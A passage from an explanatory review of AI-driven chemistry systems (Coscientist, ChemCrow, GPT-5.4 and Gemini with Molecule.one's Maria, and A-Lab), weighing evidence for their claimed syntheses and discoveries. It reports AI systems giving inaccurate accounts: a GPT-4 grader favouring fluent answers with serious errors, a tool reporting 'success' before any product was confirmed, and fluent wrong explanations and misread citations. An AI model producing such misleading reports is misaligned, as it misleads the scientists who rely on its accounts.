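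The researchers gave Coscientist a plate of stock solutions that contained phenylboronic acid, phenylacetylene, four aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. A second, empty plate sat on the heater–shaker. Coscientist had to design and carry out one reaction of each type.

Coscientist began by searching the web for suitable conditions and the proportions of the ingredients. About half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. It then chose ingredients, and in repeated runs it never mistakenly picked phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. Next it calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for a heater–shaker command, so Coscientist looked up the module in the manual and corrected the name. The new version ran.

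This correction shows that retrieved documentation can fill a gap in a model's knowledge. The error was also the easiest kind to catch, because a robot's software rejects a command that does not exist but accepts a valid command with the wrong volume.

People moved the plates by hand, though Boiko and colleagues write that no person made any decisions during the run. After the reactions, the team analysed both mixtures by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. The Suzuki mixture had a peak at 9.53 minutes whose mass spectrum matched biphenyl, two benzene rings joined directly. The Sonogashira mixture had a peak at 12.92 minutes whose spectrum matched tolane, in which a triple bond links the rings. The team also ran pure samples of both compounds for comparison, which makes the evidence of identity stronger than a mass alone.

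It is still unclear whether the biphenyl came from cross-coupling. One ring should have come from the boronic acid and the other from the aryl halide, but palladium can also join two molecules of phenylboronic acid, a common side reaction that gives the same product. A spectrum can't show which reaction made it. A control well with no aryl halide would have shown how much biphenyl formed this way, but the article's main text doesn't mention one. Using a different aryl halide would also have removed the doubt. One of the four on the plate carried a nitro group, so its Suzuki product could only have come from cross-coupling. Tolane is good evidence that a cross-coupling took place, because two molecules of phenylacetylene would join to form a heavier compound.

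The main text gives no yield for either reaction. The measurements show that the wanted products formed, as the researchers had set out to show, but a reaction that converts 2% of its starting material can also produce a clear peak. The results are enough to demonstrate that an agent can get from a typed request to a product, but not that it chose good conditions.

### Optimisation on recorded yields

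The abstract of the Coscientist article lists "the successful reaction optimization of palladium-catalysed cross-couplings" among its results. This optimisation was the sixth task and involved no new experiments. A reader could easily think that Coscientist improved the reactions in the laboratory, because the robot had also run cross-couplings of this kind.

Boiko and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two published datasets in which other chemists had measured the yield of every combination of conditions. One covered Suzuki reactions with different ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium catalyst and adjust its reactivity), bases and solvents. The other covered Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which join carbon to nitrogen, with different ligands, bases and additives. GPT-4 chose a combination and explained its choice, the program looked up the recorded yield, and GPT-4 chose again. It had at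 most 20 turns, enough to try 5.2% of the roughly 385 combinations in the first dataset and 6.9% of the roughly 290 in the second.

The researchers scored each choice by its normalised advantage,

a_i = (y_i − ȳ) / (y_max − ȳ)

where y_i is the yield of the i-th choice, ȳ is the average yield over all combinations and y_max is the highest. If the average yield is 40% and the best is 90%, a choice that gives 65% scores 0.5. The best possible choice scores 1, and random choices average 0. They also tracked the best score so far, which they called the normalised maximum advantage. This second measure can never fall, and even blind guessing usually pushes it well above 0. Twenty different random picks out of 385 have about a 65% chance of including one of the best 5%.

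GPT-4's choices improved as the game went on, which suggests that it was using the earlier results. In one version, the prompt also contained ten yields from random combinations. These yields prevented the poor first guesses that GPT-4 sometimes made without them, but both versions reached about the same best score. GPT-3.5, an older model, often failed to write its choice in the required format and produced few usable results.

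On the Suzuki data, both versions of GPT-4 also beat a standard Bayesian optimiser on both measures. The conditions the optimiser chose gave about the average yield throughout, and giving it more or fewer starting points did not help. Boiko and colleagues caution that this lack of improvement may not mean poor performance, because an optimiser can deliberately try uncertain conditions to learn about them. They recommend comparing the best score each method has reached so far, and GPT-4 was still ahead on that measure.

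The result is real, but it is limited evidence about which method is better. The optimiser was easy to beat, since it still chose no better than average after 20 trials, and a different set-up might have done better. GPT-4 also started with knowledge of palladium chemistry from its training, while the optimiser had none. That advantage is fair in practice, because a chemist would want a planner to use what is already known. But the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing chemistry from the effect of learning well from results.

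GPT-4 may also have been trained on the answers. Both datasets were published in 2018, and the researchers could not tell whether the training data included them. They argue that GPT-4's first guesses would have been better if it had. This is a good argument against GPT-4 having memorized the best conditions, but it is less convincing against vaguer recall, such as from a later paper in the training data that reported which ligands did well.

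With recorded data, unlike in a live campaign, the researchers knew the best possible yield and could see how close GPT-4 came to it. But a lookup table leaves out laboratory problems such as clogged pipettes and results that vary when a condition is repeated, and the planner can't propose anything outside the table. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4 could use a written record of yields to pick better conditions from a fixed list. It doesn't show that Coscientist could run an optimisation campaign on a robot, and later campaigns with new reactions had to test that.

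Letting the language model choose experiments directly was a design decision. In *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026; first released as a preprint in 2023), the language model instead predicts the outcome of an experiment and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Bayesian optimisation then uses these predictions to select the next trial.

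### ChemCrow's tools and its four robot syntheses

ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools, many of them programs and databases that chemists already used. GPT-4 wrote a reasoning step about the task, then named a tool and an input for it. Software ran the tool and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until GPT-4 gave a final answer. Some tools searched the web or the scientific literature. Others converted a compound's name into SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of text, looked up its price, or checked whether it was patented. Reaction tools predicted products and planned syntheses. Safety tools compared a molecule with lists of chemical weapons and explosives, and ChemCrow stopped the task if a requested molecule was on a list of controlled chemicals.

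One of ChemCrow's tools could launch a synthesis on RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated chemistry robot. The tool got a synthesis plan from IBM's planning software and converted it into robot instructions, which the platform often rejected for reasons such as "not enough solvent". GPT-4 then revised the instructions until the platform accepted them, a job that normally needs a person. The tool asked the user for permission before starting the robot. It reported success once the robot had started, so a success message did not show whether any product had formed.

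In this way ChemCrow made the insect repellent DEET and three known organocatalysts (catalysts that contain no metal). The user's requests were short. One asked it to find a thiourea (a class of sulphur compound) that speeds up the Diels–Alder reaction, then plan and carry out a synthesis. Bran and colleagues note that someone with the same tools could have used them one at a time and probably got the same result. GPT-4 picked the molecule, called the tools in a sensible order and fixed the instructions, but much of the chemistry came from IBM's planner.

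The appendix to the 2023 preprint of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, by Bran, Cox and colleagues, gives the evidence that the syntheses worked. The team passed a sample of each product mixture through liquid chromatography and measured the mass of the ions. DEET plus one proton should have a mass-to-charge ratio of 192, and they found 192.14. The three catalysts matched their calculated values equally well.

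A matching mass is weaker evidence than Coscientist's comparison with pure samples. DEET has a methyl group at the third position of its ring, and a molecule with that group at the second or fourth position would have the same mass. The main reason to believe the product was DEET is that the robot started from a compound with the methyl group already in the right place. Identifying the product as DEET therefore depends partly on the robot having used the right bottle and on that bottle having been labeled correctly.

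The gap matters more for Takemoto's catalyst, which exists in two mirror-image forms. Chemists value it because one form steers a reaction towards one mirror image of the product. The written procedure describes the starting material only as "trans", a term that covers both forms, and a mass spectrometer cannot distinguish them. Trying the catalyst in a reaction would have been a useful test, but the reported procedures end with the mass measurement. They also give no yields. The evidence that these compounds work as catalysts comes from earlier literature.

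### A new molecule 33 nanometres from its target

ChemCrow's other laboratory result was a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. The user told ChemCrow to train a model on known chromophores and suggest a new one that would absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. ChemCrow cleaned the data, trained a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) and proposed a molecule. Chemists made it in two steps in ordinary flasks, then checked it by mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives information about how atoms are connected. Its identity is therefore better supported than that of the four robot-made compounds.

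The new molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, which Bran and colleagues describe as approximately the desired property. That is 33 nanometres, or about 9%, below the target. Whether that is close depends on how well a random guess would have done. If the candidates' absorption peaks were spread evenly between 300 and 500 nanometres, a range invented for illustration, a molecule picked at random would land at least this close about a third of the time. One molecule can't show that the model was better than chance. Ten suggestions for ten different targets, with all the errors reported, would have been a much better test.

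The chromophore work ended with that measurement, and no one reports giving the 336 nm result back to ChemCrow and asking for a second molecule. No measured result determined the next reaction in the cross-couplings or the robot syntheses either, so neither paper demonstrated a closed loop in chemical synthesis.

### A GPT-4 grader against four chemists

Most of ChemCrow's 14 test tasks ended in a written answer, not an experiment. These included planning the synthesis of a drug, proposing a new catalyst and explaining how a reaction works. To see whether the tools helped, Bran and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 without tools, prompting it to act as an expert chemist. Two kinds of judge then compared the answers.

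Four expert chemists scored each answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completion of the task. The researchers shuffled the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's in a plainer style so that the chemists could not easily recognise them. The researchers also told a separate copy of GPT-4 to grade the answers as a teacher would, according to whether each one addressed the task and whether its overall thinking was correct.

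The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks. Plain GPT-4 did better on a few easy ones, such as the synthesis of paracetamol, where it could probably rely on memory. The two systems scored about the same for quality of reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. The GPT-4 grader, however, gave plain GPT-4 higher scores on average. It tended to give high scores to answers that were fluent and looked complete, including ones with serious chemical errors.

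Takemoto's catalyst is the clearest example. Plain GPT-4 proposed a six-step synthesis that began by protecting an alcohol group, although the finished catalyst contains no alcohol. The plan then added and removed several other groups for no good reason and would not have produced the catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a single step that joined two starting materials. The chemists rated ChemCrow's plan highly, but the grader gave plain GPT-4 the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis". On RoboRXN, a one-step synthesis of this kind gave a product with the right mass. Here the two ratings could be compared with a physical result, which supported the chemists' rating.

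Bran and colleagues concluded that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer. Their data fit this, but the comparison had some weaknesses. It used only 14 tasks, which the researchers had helped choose. The grader was the same model that had written half of the answers. Its instructions covered the task and the overall thinking, which may have encouraged it to reward completeness. The researchers also helped the chemists by converting the chemical names in each answer into drawn structures, since a chemist can spot an impossible step much more easily in a drawing than in a long name. They found plain GPT-4's answers difficult to convert because the names often did not match the reactions described.

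A newer model with access to chemical databases might well grade better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The four chemists did not share GPT-4's gaps, but they too judged only text, and for most of the tasks nobody tested in a laboratory whether the answer they preferred was right.

### The two systems against the five claims

Ding and colleagues discuss Coscientist and ChemCrow under the heading of verification by physical contact, but they also say that agents like ChemCrow rely on the model's own judgement to accept an answer. Each description is right about a different part of the work. The table covers only the parts that were carried out in a laboratory and produced a compound, new or known.

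| Claim | Coscientist's two couplings | ChemCrow's four robot syntheses | ChemCrow's chromophore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Corrected code ran; people moved the plates | Platform accepted the instructions; a user approved the launch | Chemists made it in flasks |
| Reading | Product peaks, but no yield in the main text | Mass of one ion per product, but no yield | Absorption peak at 336 nm |
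| Identity | Match with pure samples | Match with calculated masses only | Mass spectrometry and NMR |
| Novelty | None; both reactions were well known | None; all four compounds were known | Claimed, but the main text describes no literature search |
| Mechanism | Agent gave reasons for its choices, which nobody tested | No claim | No claim |

Readers have to take execution most on trust, because the papers don't make clear how much the agent did unaided. The preprint on Coscientist, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), lists among the authors' contributions that Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the agent's experiments, but does not describe the assistance. The journal article calls the system "(semi-)autonomous". Partial autonomy was normal at the time and remained so for years. According to the later review *Accelerating Catalyst Materials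 Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, most studies of language models in catalysis are still proofs of concept that depend on narrow tasks, hand-picked tools and considerable human oversight.

Outsiders also could not rerun Coscientist as published. The researchers briefly studied how people might misuse the system, and they cited safety concerns as their reason for withholding the full code, data and prompts until the United States regulates AI in science. The journal's reviewers could use the system through a web page, but everyone else got a simpler version that may give different results. The ChemCrow team released records of its runs and an open version with 12 of the 18 tools, but RoboRXN belongs to IBM.

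The claims about mechanism had the least support. Coscientist's reasons for choosing an aryl halide included greater reactivity and readier availability. Its choices varied from run to run, and it picked bromobenzene more often for Suzuki reactions than for Sonogashira reactions. The reasons are textbook chemistry and may well be correct. The stock plate held the iodine, bromine and chlorine versions of the same molecule, so running the three side by side would have tested the reactivity claim directly, but the article reports no such comparison.

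ChemCrow's explanations could be wrong even when it started from correct facts. In the appendix to their preprint, Bran and colleagues describe running one task five times. ChemCrow had to predict what happens when hydrogen reacts with a molecule that has a carbon–carbon triple bond, first with Lindlar's catalyst, a weakened form of palladium, and then with ordinary palladium. The reaction stops at a double bond with Lindlar's catalyst but continues to a single bond with ordinary palladium. ChemCrow's prediction tool returned the correct products in all five runs. In two of them, GPT-4 misread the second product's SMILES notation as a molecule with a double bond and said that the two catalysts differ in the shape of the double bond they produce. These explanations were as fluent as the correct ones in the other three runs.

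## Measured yields in large reaction screens

Coscientist's two cross-couplings gave the intended compounds, but the main text of that article reported no yields. In 2026 the company Molecule.one took part in two much larger campaigns. Both used its platform Maria, which combines chemistry software with a robotic laboratory. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 proposed the chemistry in the first campaign, and Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon proposed it in the second.

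### A mild oxidant for a difficult coupling

Chan–Lam coupling uses a copper catalyst to attach a nitrogen atom to an aromatic ring. The ring comes from a boronic acid and loses its boron group during the reaction. Forming each new bond leaves the copper with too many electrons to react again, so an oxidant, usually oxygen from the air, has to remove them.

The first campaign used primary sulfonamides, molecules with an SO₂NH₂ group, which many medicines contain or are made from. The SO₂ draws electrons away from the nitrogen, so the nitrogen reacts slowly, and the boronic acid decays in the meantime. The main side reaction, oxidative deboronation, replaces the boron group with an OH group, and the resulting phenol can use up more boronic acid.

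GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. TEMPO is a stable molecule with an unpaired electron, and chemists already use it with copper to oxidise alcohols. *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* (Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests of this suggestion.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that scientists who worked with Maria wrote the prompts, and that GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists reviewed the highest-ranked ones and chose four for the laboratory. Maria turned these into detailed instructions, ran the reactions and analysed the data. GPT-5.4 then used the data to propose a second round. People corrected some details of the plans. Their largest correction was to exclude the solvent DMSO, which might have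 reacted with the stronger oxidants. They also prepared reagents and repeated key reactions by hand. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told R&D World that people also wrote the manuscript. The work took three months.

TEMPO began as a minor part of the plan. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited summary of the model's reasoning, first mentions it in one of ten conditions, just after chemists asked the model to keep the same starting materials and explore other conditions. The summary describes TEMPO as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026) that with fewer experiments available the model would probably have given TEMPO low priority and missed the effect.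 The model proposed TEMPO, but its effect was found because the screen was large enough to include it.

### How a peak becomes a yield

Each reaction had a volume of 28.6 microlitres, roughly half a drop, and contained 0.4 micromoles of sulfonamide. The liquids were dispensed by an Opentrons OT-2, the model of robot that Coscientist controlled, according to the preprint's supporting information. The laboratory shook the plates at 60 °C for 18 hours, then added 0.1 micromoles of caffeine to every well as the internal standard. It then filtered the mixtures and injected them into a liquid chromatograph with a light detector and a mass spectrometer.

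The usual formula for the yield is

yield = 100% × (A_product / A_caffeine) × (n_caffeine / n_sulfonamide) / k

where A is the area under a peak, n is the amount added to the well and k is how strongly the product registers on the detector compared with the same amount of caffeine. Here n_caffeine / n_sulfonamide is 0.25. If the product's peak is twice the size of caffeine's and k is 2, the yield is 25%.

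Chemists normally find k by calibrating with a pure sample, as Liu and colleagues did for their dye. That was impractical here because the two rounds covered 122 different products. Molecule.one predicted how strongly each product absorbs light from a quantum-mechanical calculation, so the preprint calls its yields "estimated". If the calculation gave a k of 1.5 when the true value was 2, a yield of 25% would appear as 33%.

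An error in k matters less for comparisons than for absolute yields because it multiplies every reading of the same product by the same factor. If TEMPO doubles the amount of that product, the estimate still doubles. The error does affect the share of reactions above 30% yield, since it can move a product's estimated yield across that threshold.

Overlapping peaks are harder to deal with. If a by-product leaves the column together with the product, their signals add up. Suppose TEMPO raises a yield from 10% to 20%, and a by-product adds 5 points to both readings. The measured yield then goes from 15% to 25%, which is still a gain of 10 points but no longer a doubling. The overlap creates a false gain if the by-product forms only in wells with TEMPO, and hides part of a real gain if TEMPO suppresses the by-product.

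The standard analysis took three minutes per sample, which left little time for substances to separate. The team therefore reanalysed the best TEMPO condition and its controls with a method that took nearly twice as long, and reached the same conclusions. The longer method helps check for overlap, but it can't reveal an error in k, because both analyses depend on how strongly the product absorbs light.

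### Two rounds and their baselines

The first round covered all 96 pairings of 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids. Maria ran each pair under 53 sets of conditions, or 5,088 reactions in total, to compare ten oxidants with no added oxidant. With copper at 10% of the amount of sulfonamide, TEMPO gave a mean yield of 19.6%, against 12.2% without an added oxidant. Two other oxidants did about as well as no added oxidant or slightly better, and the rest did worse, often because they destroyed the boronic acid.

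In the second round, the team ran another 4,992 reactions under 52 sets of conditions, mostly variations on TEMPO, bringing the total to 10,080. Three starting materials had run out, so the team replaced them. The best condition used two TEMPO molecules per sulfonamide molecule and 20% copper. It raised the mean yield from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the number of pairs with yields above 30% from 15 of 96 (15.6%) to 36 of 96 (37.5%).

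To credit such a gain to TEMPO, a chemist needs control wells that differ only in having no TEMPO. The second round had them, with the same pairs, copper, base, solvent and temperature. In the first round, the control also differed in base and solvent, because the researchers compared the best condition they had found for each oxidant at that copper level. That comparison was fair to the control because they had tested six sets of conditions with TEMPO and six with no added oxidant in that round.

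The second round tested 42 sets of conditions for TEMPO and six for the plain control, so choosing the best of each could have inflated TEMPO's result. But each mean covers 96 pairs, which removes most of the random noise. If each well had 5 points of independent noise, choosing the best of 42 equally good conditions would add only about 1 point, compared with the measured gain of 8.6. A fault that affected a whole plate would not average out, but yields generally rose with the amount of TEMPO across several copper levels, which is the best evidence against such a fault.

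The comparison leaves out the best published method. In 2025 Gandhi, Brown and colleagues published a screen of 3,904 reactions of the same type of coupling. Rzymkowski and colleagues used it to choose their starting conditions. According to the summary of GPT-5.4's reasoning, the earlier screen favoured the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane, which doesn't appear in the new campaign's lists of conditions. The measurements show that TEMPO improves on air alone in the mixtures Maria tested, but they don't show that it improves on the best published method for each pair.

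Some failures also do not show in the average yield. OpenAI reports higher yields with TEMPO for 7 of 8 boronic acids (88%) and 10 of 12 sulfonamides (83%). These counts use each starting material's average yield over all its partners, so a particular pair can still do worse with TEMPO.

The screen offers limited evidence about why TEMPO works. At 20% copper, the estimated yield of the deboronation product fell from 37.3% to 30.2% as the yield of the coupling product rose. TEMPO may protect the boronic acid, or it may speed up the coupling so that less boronic acid is left to decay. As with hypochlorite in Liu and colleagues' dye reaction, the final amounts fit both explanations. Heating the boronic acid with copper and TEMPO but no sulfonamide would help distinguish them. Rzymkowski and colleagues call protection a hypothesis that needs more study.

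### Fourteen pairs at the bench

A reaction run in half a drop of liquid can give a different yield from the same reaction in a flask, for several reasons. A pipetting error of a fraction of a microlitre matters when the robot transfers only 2 microlitres. The screen used a solid base on small beads and mixed the wells by shaking the plate, while the bench reactions used loose powder stirred by a magnetic bar. The screen also had to use a third of the bench concentration to keep everything dissolved. In a simple reaction between two dissolved molecules, that would make each molecule react about a third as fast. Byrski told R&D World that yields tend to be lower at microlitre scale than at larger scales.

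Oxygen exposure may also have differed between the plates and the bench vials. The laboratory filled the plates under argon and then sealed them with foil in ordinary air, whereas at the bench a needle through each cap let air into the vial. If some argon stayed in the wells, the controls would have been short of oxidant while TEMPO supplied it in the other wells, which could bias the comparison between them.

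Chemists ran 14 pairs at the bench with and without TEMPO, using over 500 times as much sulfonamide as in the screen. TEMPO increased the amount of product in 11 pairs and more than doubled it in eight. OpenAI describes this as confirmation of the screen, but only four of the pairs were chosen from it. Those four had given relatively high yields with TEMPO, so they were more likely than average to do well again. Nine of the other ten used a new boronic acid, so they tested whether the effect extends to other molecules.

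For the first four pairs, the chemists purified the products and confirmed their identity by NMR. They also measured the yields by NMR, comparing each product's signal with that of a weighed standard. This method doesn't depend on how strongly the product absorbs light. The controls used 40% copper and the TEMPO reactions 10%, the levels that had worked best for each in the first round.

| Sulfonamide | Ring from the boronic acid | Product-to-standard peak ratio, without and with TEMPO | NMR yield, without and with TEMPO |
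|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Bromobenzene | 2-Fluoropyridine | 0.50, 1.87 | 10%, 33% |
| 4-Nitrobenzene | 6-(Trifluoromethyl)pyridine | 2.26, 7.21 | 27%, 59% |
| 4-Bromo-3-fluorobenzene | Benzene | 2.60, 2.12 | 49%, 42% |
| 5-Bromothiophene | 6-Chloropyridine | 2.19, 6.63 | 36%, 99% |

The two methods gave the same direction for every change but not always the same size. For the second pair, the peak ratio more than tripled while the NMR yield roughly doubled. A peak ratio also can't be read as a yield, since a ratio of about 2.2 in the table corresponds to a 27% yield for one product and a 36% yield for another. This gap could come from differences in absorption or from losses during purification, which lower the NMR yield.

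The other ten pairs have only peak ratios. Seven used electron-poor boronic acids, whose rings carry groups or atoms that draw electrons away, and TEMPO helped all seven. It helped only one of the three electron-rich boronic acids, and in one of the failures the product fell by about three-quarters. A set with more electron-rich boronic acids would probably have had a lower success rate than 8 in 10.

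If TEMPO had no effect and each pair was equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of 14 would go up about 3% of the time. Together with the much larger screen, this is good evidence that TEMPO helps in this type of mixture. Repeating individual pairs would show how much each result varies.

It is also slightly unclear how much TEMPO the chemists used. The preprint reports two TEMPO molecules per sulfonamide molecule for the last ten TEMPO reactions, but the written procedure specifies one, and the weight it lists matches that. If the procedure is correct, nobody tested the optimised amount at the bench, because the first four reactions also used one. TEMPO would still have helped, but only the screen would support the optimised recipe.

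### One fault in nearly 384 experiments

The second campaign began on 2 October 2026. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* and *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, both summarise a TechCrunch report on it. The researchers asked Gemini and Maria to find a valuable use for new reagents, with all the steps in one container. Within three days the system had an idea and a detailed plan.

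The plan was to join two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond. *Google DeepMind und Molecule.one entwickeln mit KI in 31 Tagen*, a report on the German trade site bionity, lists amines, aldehydes and amination among its keywords, so the building blocks appear to be amines and aldehydes. Amines contain nitrogen, and aldehydes contain a carbon–oxygen double bond. An amination would first link the two through the amine's nitrogen, and a second step would remove that nitrogen and join the carbon atoms on either side. Chemists would value such a method because amines and aldehydes are easy to buy, and many drugs contain the carbon–carbon bonds it would make.

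Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots ran it. The analysis found some promising intermediates but almost no sign that the nitrogen had been removed. The intermediates suggested that the early chemistry had worked and the problem came later, which narrowed the search for its cause.

Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI system had noticed beforehand. Almost all of the more than 380 failures had this cause, so as evidence against the idea being tested, they were closer to one repeated experiment than to hundreds of separate ones. Mixing the ingredients two at a time before the main run might have exposed the problem in a few wells.

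One of the 384 experiments did work, and it lacked the problem ingredient, so it served as an unplanned control. A single success could have been a fluke, so the chemists ran tests of their own before returning to automation. Gemini and Maria then planned a new round that replaced the ingredient and changed other conditions, and 37 of 96 experiments succeeded. In the last round, six of seven reactions worked in a single container.

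The later successes show that the reaction can work despite the first round's failure. They are weaker evidence about what caused that failure, because the second round changed several things at once. Running the same wells with only the problem ingredient replaced would test the cause more directly, as would mixing the two suspected ingredients alone and identifying what forms.

The success rates are also weak evidence of how much the method improved. By the last round the researchers knew more about which reactions to try, and six successes out of seven is compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to nearly 100%. A reaction counted as a success if the expected change occurred, even if the yield was low, so these counts are not comparable with the mean yields in the TEMPO study.

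### Novelty claims and commercial interest

Rzymkowski and colleagues make a fairly narrow claim of novelty for TEMPO. To their knowledge, nobody had shown that it improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides compared with air alone. Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists Chan–Lam coupling is named after, had already tried TEMPO with his colleagues in early work on the reaction, where it occasionally did better than oxygen. Rzymkowski and colleagues found only two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or a close relative.

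The evidence for the claim is the judgement of four outside chemists and a literature search, which Byrski says included the chemistry database SciFinder. The preprint thanks Lam and Abigail Doyle, a co-author of the 2025 screen, for comments, and few people would be better placed to spot earlier work. But a search can't find results that companies never published. OpenAI says the stronger test is whether independent laboratories can reproduce the result.

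According to the bionity report, most product structures from the nitrogen-deleting reaction have no exact match in Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0, two catalogues of molecules that chemists can order. This is some evidence that the reaction could provide molecules that are hard to buy, but it doesn't show that the molecules are new, and even a new molecule can come from an old reaction. The researchers also found that the AI system had misread some of the papers it cited. Such errors don't necessarily affect the measured products, but they seriously weaken any claim of novelty that relies on the system's own reading.

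All three companies benefit from favourable results. OpenAI and Google sell access to their models, and Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* offers Maria to drug companies and AI developers. Byrski told R&D World that he knew OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, before the project. These are good reasons to want an outside check, though they don't make the measurements wrong. The TEMPO procedures are public, so other chemists can try the reaction, but they can't recalculate the 25.2% mean yield because Molecule.one treats its yield formula as confidential and Byrski says there is no plan to release the screen's raw data.

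## A-Lab: identifying materials from diffraction data

Products are much harder to identify at A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, than in the Chan–Lam screen. In that screen, chemists knew which product they were looking for, and they could purify a few samples and confirm the product by NMR. A-Lab makes inorganic solids, often several in one crucible, which chemists usually can't easily separate. The lab identifies them by powder XRD, and for each target it has only a calculated crystal structure to compare with the measurement.

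Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) praised the robotics but argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the diffraction data did not establish that A-Lab had made any new materials. In January 2026, *Nature* corrected the A-Lab paper, lowering the count to 36 of 57 and replacing "novel" in the title with "inorganic".

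### From a calculated crystal to a scanned powder

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals whose energies researchers have calculated with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics. To predict whether a crystal is stable, they compare it with its competitors:

decomposition energy = (energy of the target) − (energy of the best mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition)

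A negative value means that the target should be stable at absolute zero. For an oxide of magnesium and nickel, the competitors would include a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide.

The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes how the team chose its targets. The team started with compounds marked "theoretical", which had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large collection of known structures. They kept those that were stable or within 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom of stability, which is about 1 kilojoule per mole of atoms. They then removed compounds that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from published papers. Of the 432 that remained, 146 were expected to survive in air, and from these the team picked the ones whose starting powders were easy to get.

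The first recipes came from models trained on 33,343 published procedures. These models are much narrower than the language models behind Coscientist or Maria. One model identified known materials similar to the target and selected starting powders based on those used to make them. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, a phosphate of magnesium and nickel, the closest useful match was a phosphate of barium and magnesium. A second model proposed a temperature. Together, the models produced up to five recipes for each target.

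Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dried the slurry in a crucible. A furnace held each sample at the chosen temperature for four hours. After the sample cooled, a machine ground it, and a robot arm put the powder into the diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. If no recipe gave a product that was more than 50% target material by weight, a planning program called ARROWS³ used the results to propose new recipes. It stopped when a new recipe succeeded or it had none left to try.

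Good evidence supports the execution claim. According to the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, A-Lab processed 2,455 samples in about a year and a half with an average fault rate of about 3.9%, and broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples. These figures cover faults that interrupted the work, but a sample could also change in a furnace that was working properly. When A-Lab tried to make CaCr₂P₂O₉, some of the phosphate evaporated. The team found this by measuring the elements directly, which showed 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the expected 0.66.

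### How software reads the pattern

A crystal repeats the same small box of atoms, called the unit cell, in every direction. X-rays reflect strongly from its layers of atoms only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the X-ray wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and θ is half the angle shown on a diffraction plot. The peak positions therefore give the size of the unit cell, and the peak heights depend on which atoms the cell contains and where they are. The pattern of a mixture is the sum of its compounds' patterns, and the peaks often overlap.

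For each target, A-Lab's software collected the known structures containing the same elements and added the calculated structure of the target. It simulated 200 diffraction patterns from each structure, with variations such as strained crystals and impurity peaks, and trained a neural network to recognise them. To analyse a real scan, it ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off. The answer was the compound that most versions chose, and the confidence was the share of versions that chose it.

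This confidence is a weak check on identity because all 100 versions were trained on the same simulated patterns. If the true compound is missing from the training set, none of them can identify it, and they may give the same wrong answer. The target's pattern also comes from the prediction the experiment is supposed to test, a mild form of the experimenters' regress.

Szymanski and colleagues found that the calculations also overestimated the volume of the unit cell by about 4% on average. They trained another model that reduced the typical error to 1.78%, or about 0.6% in the length of a cell's side. The unit cells of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide differ in length by only 1.0%, so an error of this size can matter when the software has to tell related compounds apart.

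The next step was Rietveld refinement, which fits a calculated diffraction pattern to the measured one by adjusting a model of the crystal structures present. It gives the proportion of each compound by weight. A common measure of the mismatch is

R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ]

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the i-th angle, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise readings. A perfect fit has an R_wp of zero.

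People normally decide which parts of the model to adjust and in what order. At A-Lab, a program trained by reinforcement learning made these decisions, and it was rewarded for lowering R_wp in few steps. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. They tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, and it recovered roughly the correct proportions of 56% and 44%. This was narrow preparation for targets that covered 33 elements. The program was also not rewarded for checking whether a different set of compounds would fit just as well.

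When the automated fit was poor, a person analysed the pattern. If that person suspected the atoms were less ordered than predicted, the team fitted a disordered version of the target instead. This substitution became one of the main points in the dispute.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

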